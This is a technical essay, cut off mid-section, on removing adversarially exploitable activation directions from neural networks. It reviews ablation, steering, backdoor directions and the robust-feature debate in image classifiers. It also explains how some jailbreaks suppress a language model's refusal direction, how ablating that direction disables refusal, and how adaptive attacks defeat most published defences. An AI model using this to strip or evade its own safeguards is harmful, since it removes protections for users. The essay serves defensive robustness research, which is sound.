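# Can adversarially exploitable directions be removed from a neural network without removing useful capability?

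## What does it mean to remove an exploitable direction, and how would we know it was free?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training sets from examples. An image classifier turns a picture into a label. A language model turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a chat model writes its answers by drawing from those probabilities one token at a time. Work from 2013 onward showed that attackers can change the label a classifier gives a photograph by altering the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Users of chat models later found prompts that produce answers the models would not normally give. Both kinds of attack change the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and some of these changes lie along directions that researchers can identify. Removing those directions is an obvious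 remedy, but how much useful capability would be lost depends on what else the network uses them for.

### Activations, features and directions

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of d numbers for each input or token, called the activation and written h here. In a transformer, the design behind current language models and many image classifiers, the layers share a running activation vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its own output to it. That output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so an early edit reaches every later layer.

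A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the text being in French. (The vision literature uses the word more loosely, for any function of the input that correlates with the label.) Many features seem to correspond to a direction, a unit vector v in activation space. The dot product of v with the activation vector h then measures how strongly the feature is present, and moving h along v changes the model's behaviour accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats this as an approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. Anyone who speaks of removing "the" direction for a behaviour is assuming that the approximation holds.

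Researchers usually find a direction by averaging the network's activations on inputs that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on inputs that do not. When they don't know in advance what to look for, they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that represents each activation using a few features from a large learned dictionary.

Directions need not be perpendicular. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out that the language model Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream but must distinguish more than 128,000 tokens. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which is the false signal that one feature adds to the reading of another.

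### What an attacker does with a direction

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer hasn't changed. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, whose size is limited to a budget ε, to an input x so that the model labels x + δ differently from x. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the worst-case perturbation of each input within the budget. A non-robust feature is one that predicts the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

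A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Unlike a bounded adversarial perturbation, a jailbreak can differ from an ordinary prompt by any amount, which makes it harder to treat mathematically. Both change the model's activations, which in turn changes its output. An exploitable direction is one along which an attacker can push activations to cause unwanted behaviour.

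### Four ways to intervene

Ablation deletes the component of an activation along v:

h′ = h − (v·h) v

Projecting a unit vector v out of an activation h gives h′ = h − v vᵀh, so v·h′ = 0 for every input. The same projection can be applied to the weights. If a matrix W writes into the residual stream, replacing it with W − v vᵀW stops it from writing along v, and doing this to every such matrix removes the direction permanently.

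However, zero is not always a neutral value. Activations may have a large component along a direction even on ordinary inputs, and deleting it can leave an activation that later layers cannot use. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced nonsense after ablation for this reason. This damage results from the choice of zero, so it is weak evidence about whether the model needed the information.

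Steering means changing activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. Its simplest form is addition:

h′ = h + s v

Every activation moves by the same amount s, including those that had nothing wrong with them. Clamping is gentler. Writing p for v·h, it keeps p within a range from a to b:

h′ = h + (min(max(p, a), b) − p) v

If p already lies in the range, the clamp leaves it unchanged. A clamp can also be one-sided. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes both versions, a cap that gives p′ = min(p, b) and a floor that gives p′ = max(p, a).

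Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, defended against jailbreaks by restricting a direction that the model went on using. The direction measures how close a chat model is to its default assistant character, which some jailbreaks try to make it abandon. Keeping the projection onto this direction above a threshold, in 8 of 64 layers of one model and 16 of 80 layers of another, cut harmful responses to such jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four ability tests. They chose the best setting from a sweep scored on those same measures, so the 60% figure is probably somewhat too high.

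The remaining option is to retrain the network so that it no longer relies on v. Adversarial training does this by training on worst-case perturbed inputs. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations instead and trains the model to behave correctly despite the perturbation. Unlike applying a formula to a frozen network, retraining may let the network develop another way of doing whatever v did.

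### A worked example

Take an exploitable direction v and a useful direction w, both of length one, with cosine c = v·w. Suppose an activation contains the useful feature at strength a and the exploitable one at strength b, so that h = a w + b v. A later layer that reads the useful feature by projection gets

w·h = a + b c

The term b c is interference, and an attacker who can raise b can corrupt the reading at will. Now ablate v. The activation becomes a (w − c v), and the reading becomes

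w·h′ = a (1 − c²)

Ablation removes the attacker's contribution entirely, but it also removes part of the useful signal. The signal keeps 91% of its strength when the cosine c between the two directions is 0.3, and only 36% when c is 0.8. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, and ablating one weakens the signal along the other by about 0.02%. If a network's features pointed in random directions, removing an exploitable one would nearly always take away little useful signal.

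The shrinkage is the same fraction on every input, so a later layer could in principle undo it by multiplying the reading by 1/(1 − c²), but this would also amplify whatever else is in the activation. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) states that any linear map that deletes v and leaves w untouched must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − c²). This minimum is 1.05 at c = 0.3 and 1.67 at c = 0.8, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1 or −1, where no such map exists.

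The cosine between two directions is a poor guide to an edit's side effects in a full-sized model, where many nonlinear steps follow the edit. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three language models towards about fifty behaviours each, by adding vectors to their activations, and scored the effect on 67 behaviours. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement of it 23%. One reason is that a cosine is symmetric and the effects are not. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. A low cosine with a direction one cares about is therefore weak evidence that an edit is safe. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) instead compares the steering vector with a gradient,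 the local direction along which an ability is most sensitive to change, which at least ties w to something the model does.

### Unused, replaceable or needed

How much useful capability is lost by removing a direction depends on which of three situations holds. In the first, the network doesn't use the direction on ordinary inputs, so removal is free. The clearest example is a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants by slipping a trigger pattern into the training data. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) took 33 image classifiers with working backdoors, computed the direction that each trigger produced, and removed it from the weights. On average, the attack's success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The method required knowing the trigger, which a real defender would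 not know. Backdoors are also close to the most favourable case, because the attacker added the feature to a network that had no other use for it.

Alternatively, the network may use the direction without needing it, because other features carry the same information, or could after more training or in a larger network. Removing the direction then takes more computation, and perhaps a larger network, but doesn't reduce the network's eventual capability.

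Alternatively, the network may depend on the direction because nothing else available can perform the same function. Removing it then reduces the network's ability, however much retraining follows. Researchers use the term "entanglement" when one direction or component serves both the exploited behaviour and a useful ability.

Accuracy drops right after an ablation whether the network needs the direction or could learn to replace it. Only retraining can distinguish the two cases, and if accuracy does not recover, the cause may still be poor training. The answer may also differ between directions in the same model, and an attacker may have dozens to choose from.

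### Deleting a safeguard and deleting a weakness

Much of the evidence on language models concerns the refusal direction, whose strength governs whether a chat model declines a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that ablating it disables refusal with little effect on other abilities, although *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that refusal separates less cleanly from other abilities in models that reason at length before answering. This ablation removes a safeguard, whereas a defender wants to remove the directions an attacker exploits. The fact that refusal can be disabled with little loss of capability therefore does not imply that it can be made robust with similarly little loss.

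An exploitable direction and a useful one can be the same direction in activation space. Arditi and colleagues found that one class of jailbreak works by suppressing the refusal direction, so ablating that direction would help the attacker by disabling refusal. It would help to keep the activation along this direction high when a harmful request arrives, either by setting a minimum value or by training. The model may then start to decline harmless requests, so tests of this defense should measure over-refusal.

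### Measuring the gain and the cost

For chat models, the gain is usually a fall in the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. This rate depends on how success is judged. Arditi and colleagues scored answers separately on whether they contained stock refusal phrases and whether another model rated them unsafe, because an answer without a refusal phrase may still be incoherent or harmless.

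Removing a direction is free if it doesn't reduce utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) measures utility with a typical set of tests: MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and TriviaQA, which asks for facts in free text.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge, by multiple-choice questions across academic subjects |
| GSM8K | Reasoning in several steps, by school-level mathematics problems |
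| IFEval | Instruction following, by requests whose fulfilment a program can check, such as a word limit |
| Over-refusal tests, such as XSTest | The share of harmless requests, many worded to sound dangerous, that the model declines |

One robustness score and one capability score are weak evidence that a direction was removed without losing capability, because almost any intervention can trade one for the other by changing its strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends reporting results over a range of strengths and testing the behaviours that were supposed to stay the same. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, limit how far any one utility score may fall and then compare how safe each defence can get within that limit. Evaluations should also include controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026)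 repeats its interventions with other vectors of the same length, and with vectors computed from shuffled labels, before attributing an effect to the chosen direction.

Even a careful comparison can miss a lost ability, because it can only detect losses on the tests that were run. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering barely changed MMLU and TriviaQA scores but made jailbreaks succeed more often, so the intervention would have looked harmless on the two knowledge tests alone. Assogba and colleagues found that their defence left MMLU nearly unchanged even at large gains in safety, while IFEval fell roughly in line with those gains. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues reviewed the existing test suites for steering and found that each covers only some of the possible side effects. One widely used suite checks only fluency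 and instruction following.

The gain is just as easy to overstate, since a defence that stops known attacks may fail against an attacker who adapts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences of language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Ablating v will stop attacks that relied on it, so the success rate on an old list of attacks will drop, but another direction may lead to the same behaviour. The network would then still have the weakness, despite losing any capability the ablation removed.

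## Are the features that fool image classifiers useful ones?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some of the patterns attackers exploit also help a classifier recognise ordinary images. If so, removing the weakness means giving up information that the network was using. Earlier work tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the high dimension of images or by chance patterns in the training data, which implied that a better-trained classifier would lose the weakness and keep its accuracy.

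### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over images and their labels. The feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

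E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative by perturbing the inputs. Ordinary training weights features by how well they predict the label, whether or not they are robust, whereas adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust ones.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out the linear case. Let a be a unit vector, and let σ be the standard deviation of a·x over ordinary images, with mean zero. If the attacker can move an image by a distance of at most ε, the robust usefulness of the feature f(x) = a·x/σ is

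E[y · f(x)] − ε/σ

A direction is therefore fragile when ordinary images vary little along it. For example, suppose a feature's correlation with the label is 0.5 and an attacker can shift an image by up to 0.5 along the feature's direction. If the standard deviation of ordinary images along that direction (σ) is 2, the attack lowers the correlation to 0.25, but if σ is 0.5, the correlation drops to −0.5.

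Goh then looked at the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Among the main axes along which these images vary, the fragile ones each predicted the label poorly, but adding many of them together produced a feature that was both useful and fragile. If deep networks also combine many weak, fragile signals, deleting a single direction would reduce accuracy only slightly and give little protection.

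Goh also found a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that fits the definition, yet a defender could delete the fragile feature from the mixture without losing anything useful. We therefore need experiments to find out whether removing non-robust features reduces accuracy.

### A training set without non-robust features

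Ilyas and colleagues first tried removing non-robust features from the data. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used it to rebuild every training image. To rebuild an image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer had nearly the same activations as for x. The rebuilt image keeps the label of x and contains the features of x that the robust network uses. Anything else comes from the random starting image and so should not predict the label.

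They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images with standard training and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

| Training method and images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
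| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The budget ε is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 2 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

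Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when the data contained mostly robust features, so the training method alone can't explain the vulnerability to adversarial examples. Standard accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.4%, but that drop is a poor estimate of how much the non-robust features contributed to accuracy. The control network also lost almost 8 points, even though its images kept the features that a standard network uses, so most of the loss probably comes from training on rebuilt images and testing on real ones.

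### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the non-robust features. They changed each training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as a chosen wrong class, and then gave the image that wrong label. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, each image's label was a wrong class picked at random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". To a person, the images in both versions look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. Both versions were tested on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine broad animal classes.

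| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with the next class.

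The next-class result is the more surprising of the two. The fresh network classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, although every deer it had seen in training was labeled "dog". A network that learned what a person sees in those training images would call deer "dogs" and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The training images labeled "deer" were pictures of cats with a faint perturbation, so only the perturbation could have connected that label with real deer. The perturbation must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of deer. If it had consisted only of quirks of the attacked network, learning them would not have helped the fresh network classify the test photographs.

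Two checks support this reading. Ilyas and colleagues tested the same network on photographs whose labels they had shifted by one class, so that a network that had learned the visible content would score well. It scored only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the invisible signal than on the visible one. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the pattern reversed, with accuracy of 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Perturbations made with a robust network therefore carry little of the learnable signal found in perturbations of the same size made with a standard network.

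The experiment measures what non-robust features can do alone, not what a classifier would lose without them, since robust features might carry the same information. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial two-dimensional example in which ordinary training uses a predictive but fragile coordinate, even though a classifier that ignores it is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Tsipras and colleagues had already proved that in other artificial problems, a classifier can't ignore the fragile features without losing accuracy.

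### Could something else explain the result?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with its authors' replies. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), questioned the version of the experiment with random classes. A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly, though it can't reverse it. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling destroys the feature's correlation with the label, but the perturbation then moves the feature by 0.1 towards whichever label the image received. This restores a faint correlation that a network could learn from.

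To measure this, Goh took ten provably robust features from a robust linear classifier and trained a linear model on them alone. With the random-class images, this model reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so robust features can account for a good part of the 63.3%. Features from a deeper robust network might account for more. With the next-class images, the model reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. In that version, each robust feature still strongly indicates the original class, and a change of 0.1 is too small to reverse that. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly drive most of the accuracy in the next-class version.

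The next-class version also helps show that Goh's mixed features can't be the whole explanation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that perturbing such a mixture would reverse only its useless ingredient. The robust ingredient would still indicate the original class, so a network that learned it would get the test photographs wrong. The fresh network did well on them, so at least some of the features it learned were themselves both fragile and predictive. Another possible explanation for such features is overlap between feature directions inside the network.

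Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the fresh network was copying the old one through its labels, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the fresh network can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, but copied features would help it classify the test photographs only if they were useful there, as Engstrom and colleagues had claimed.

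### Useful for which task?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, proposed a stricter test of usefulness, which is that a feature should help a network no matter how the network learns. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 in a robust and a non-robust version, following Ilyas and colleagues, and trained networks on each version in four ways. One was ordinary classification. The other three use no labels:

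- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same image;
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches;
- diffusion, in which it removes added noise.

Li and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original images. In the worst of the four cases, networks trained on robust features kept 79% of the original accuracy, and networks trained on non-robust features kept 31%. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained to classify, but poorly between networks that had learned in different ways.

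Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, and compare them to backdoor patterns, which also predict a label without meaning anything. The comparison fails when it comes to removal, because non-robust features, unlike backdoor triggers, occur in ordinary images and predict the label there, so a classifier may well lose accuracy without them. The experiments do show that this loss need not extend to networks trained with other objectives. Those networks have their own non-robust features, which Li and colleagues found just as hard to transfer.

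Removing non-robust features can help on other tasks. Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, took networks trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet and reused them for 12 other classification tasks, as well as for detecting objects and tracing their outlines. Adversarially trained networks consistently matched or beat standard ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. A feature that raises accuracy on the original task may therefore be useless or even harmful on another.

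A feature's value can also change when the task stays the same but the image quality drops. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of medical image in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with random classes, a network trained only on perturbed tissue slides classified ordinary slides with 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, though some of this may be the leakage that Goh measured. They also compared ordinary with adversarial training, on clean images and on images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

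| Images | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points. It raised accuracy on damaged images by 8 to 33 points in most of the datasets, with the exception of pneumonia X-rays. Removing these features would therefore reduce accuracy at a hospital whose scanner produces consistently clean images, but might improve it at one with varied equipment. However, Mouton and colleagues didn't train the ordinary networks on damaged images, which could have narrowed the gap without adversarial training.

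Non-robust features seem to do some harm even on clean images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard network correctly classified 5,002 images that the adversarially trained network got wrong, and the reverse was true for 2,140 images, giving the standard network a net advantage of nearly 6 percentage points in accuracy.

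To find out what caused the standard network's mistakes, Zhang and colleagues filtered out fine detail, which contains much of the non-robust signal. The network then classified 31.8% of those 2,140 photographs correctly, up from none. On the 5,002 photographs that only the standard network had classified correctly, a stronger filter cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. The improvement on the 2,140 photographs is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were selected for the network's failure on them and almost any change to the images could only raise its score. Fine detail was still probably misleading the network in some of these cases.

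Small changes to the images did not solve the problem either. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group that only the robust network classified correctly, but others replaced them, so the size of the group hardly changed. That would happen if many photographs lie close to the boundary between two classes, where small changes cause some errors and correct others.

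### Robust and non-robust features can share a pattern

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that robust and non-robust features are often entangled in standard networks, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as separate parts of an image that a good enough method could isolate. They hypothesise that many non-robust features respond to small patterns within larger patterns that people can recognise. An attacker can disturb the small pattern with a tiny perturbation without visibly changing the larger one.

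They distinguish robust features, non-robust features that are entangled with robust ones, and non-robust features that stand alone. If robust features are built on patterns that many networks use, as they hypothesize, adversarial examples made with a robust network should fool other networks more often than examples made with a standard network. They found that this was the case. The evidence is indirect, and they claim only that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones.

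If they are right, removing non-robust features could do very different amounts of harm, depending on the feature. Removing one that stands alone loses only its own contribution, while removing an entangled one might also make the network worse at detecting something a person would call a real feature of the image, unless the network learns a more robust way to detect it.

Entanglement may also explain why Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilt images gave less protection than they first seemed to. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different attack budget, letting the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The network trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues had found a similar gap and took it to mean that robust features alone don't make a network robust, because part of the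 weakness lies in the model.

Crawford and colleagues propose instead that the network had learned non-robust features again. To check, they used the supposedly robust network to rebuild the images a second time. The new images resembled those made with a standard network much more than those made with an adversarially trained one. They suggest that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, which a network trained in the ordinary way on robust images can still learn. If so, cleaning the training data is not enough to keep an exploitable feature out of a network, and the training method must also discourage it.

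### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial examples contain useful features. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), part of the *Distill* discussion, showed that others don't. Nakkiran made adversarial examples to fool one CIFAR-10 network while leaving the predictions of ten similar networks unchanged. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary adversarial examples. On a newly trained network, they succeeded only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary ones.

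Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both sets of examples. A new network trained on the ordinary examples classified 23.7% of normal test photographs correctly. A network trained on the special examples scored 2.5% on the normal test photographs and 75.9% on test photographs with shifted labels. It had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, because the perturbations contained nothing else to learn.

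A second demonstration by Nakkiran used data with no fragile features. The task was to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can solve it and withstand perturbations of 0.9 per pixel, where white is 1 and black is −1. Nakkiran trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of the examples, including those with wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. Its weakness came from memorising the wrong labels, and stopping earlier would have avoided it without any loss of real ability.

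Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that enough adversarial examples exploit useful features for the problem to persist despite better training, not that all of them do. They also took the failure of Nakkiran's examples to transfer as support for their account. If two networks learn the same useful features from the same kind of data, perturbing those features should fool both, whereas perturbing one network's quirks should fool only that network.

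Crawford and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how much each successful attack on one network changed the average output of four others, trained identically from different random starting points. They called the adversarial example a bug if that average hardly changed. Under their loosest threshold, which allows a change of up to a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes, the share of bugs depended strongly on the size of the perturbation.

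| Largest change per pixel value | Share of bugs, ordinary training | Share of bugs, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Very small perturbations against an ordinary network mostly exploit quirks of that network, while larger ones almost always change something that the other networks also use. The measure isn't perfect, since five networks with the same architecture could share a quirk that has no predictive value. But Crawford and colleagues confirmed that a fresh network learns almost nothing about ordinary photographs from perturbations chosen not to transfer, with accuracies of 11.3% for random classes and 7.8% for the next class.

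Some exploitable directions therefore carry predictive signal and others carry none, and a defence can affect one sort without the other. Earlier work by Yihao Zhang and co-workers had found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that avoids solutions where a small change to the weights greatly increases the error, gave some robustness to small perturbations with no drop in standard accuracy. Crawford and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, where it cut the share of bugs among successful attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average perturbation needed to alter a feature that the networks shared stayed at 0.013 per pixel value, the same as after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051, but that network's standard accuracy was 87.8%, against 94.1% for the ordinary one.

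## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Adversarially trained image classifiers usually get fewer unaltered images right than ordinary ones do. No training method can avoid this loss if the task forces it, but if the cause is too little data or too small a network, a defender may be able to keep the accuracy by using more data or a larger network. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that the loss is unavoidable in an artificial task, and researchers have since disagreed about whether photographs resemble that task.

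Most attack budgets in these studies limit the change to each input value. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031.

### A task that forces a choice

In the task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier receives one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also receives d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

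With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, a third the size of its mean, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by 2η, which is 0.06 here. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. A change of this size is far too small to reverse the sign of the strong feature.

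A classifier could try to combine both kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that holds for every possible combination. Let u be the probability that a classifier contradicts both kinds when they indicate the same label. Let v be the probability that it follows the strong feature when they conflict. On ordinary inputs they agree with probability p, and then the label they indicate is correct. When they conflict, the weak features come from the correct class. The classifier's error rate is therefore

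standard error = p u + (1 − p) v

The attack reverses the weak features, so agreement becomes conflict and conflict becomes agreement. With probability p, the strong feature is right and the weak ones now contradict it. Otherwise both indicate the wrong label. This gives

robust accuracy = p v + (1 − p) u

Suppose the standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ now stands for an error rate and not a perturbation. Then p u + (1 − p) v is at most δ, and multiplying both sides by p/(1 − p) gives

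p v + p² u/(1 − p) ≤ δ p/(1 − p)

Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left side is then at least as large as the robust accuracy, so

robust accuracy ≤ δ p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19.

| Standard accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The strong feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, where it conflicts with the other features. To keep its errors down to 1%, a classifier can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those conflicts. Under attack, 95% of inputs look like conflicts, and the strong feature is right on all of those inputs. The classifier still follows it at most a fifth of the time, so its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

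More training data can't help, since the limit applies even when the distribution is known exactly. Ablation can't help either, because the direction that the attacker exploits is the same one that raises accuracy above 95%. That direction weights the weak features equally and contains all their information. Projecting it out leaves a classifier with 95% standard and 95% robust accuracy, and retraining can't recover the lost accuracy because what remains of the weak features is noise.

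### Are real classes far enough apart?

The theorem assumes an attack strong enough to make one class look like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues tested this assumption in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) on four image collections, including handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN). They measured the distance between each pair of images from different classes as the largest difference in any one pixel value.

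| Images | Attack budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Distance as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. The smallest distances from test images to training images of another class are slightly larger. Every distance is more than twice the budget, so an attacker can't move two images of different classes to the same point.

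Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are separated. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign each image to the class with the nearest member. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the class of cats and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so cats remain the closest class. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from image classification itself.

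However, this classifier needs the distance to every possible image of a cat, and a training set contains only some of them. A new image of a cat could be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. Yang and colleagues also built networks that are accurate and robust on some of the datasets. This shows that a network can represent such a classifier, but not that training on a limited set of examples would find one.

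The measurements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because samples from the artificial task would look well separated too, even though its classes overlap. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, any two inputs from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attack budget is only 0.06. Random variation across thousands of features produces these large distances. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the artificial classes are not truly separated, but distances within a sample can't show whether real classes are.

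People provide better evidence that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) argues that people classify accurately and are robust to perturbations too small for them to notice. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that a robust classifier can have good accuracy, but not that it can match the highest accuracy a network can reach.

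### Paying with data

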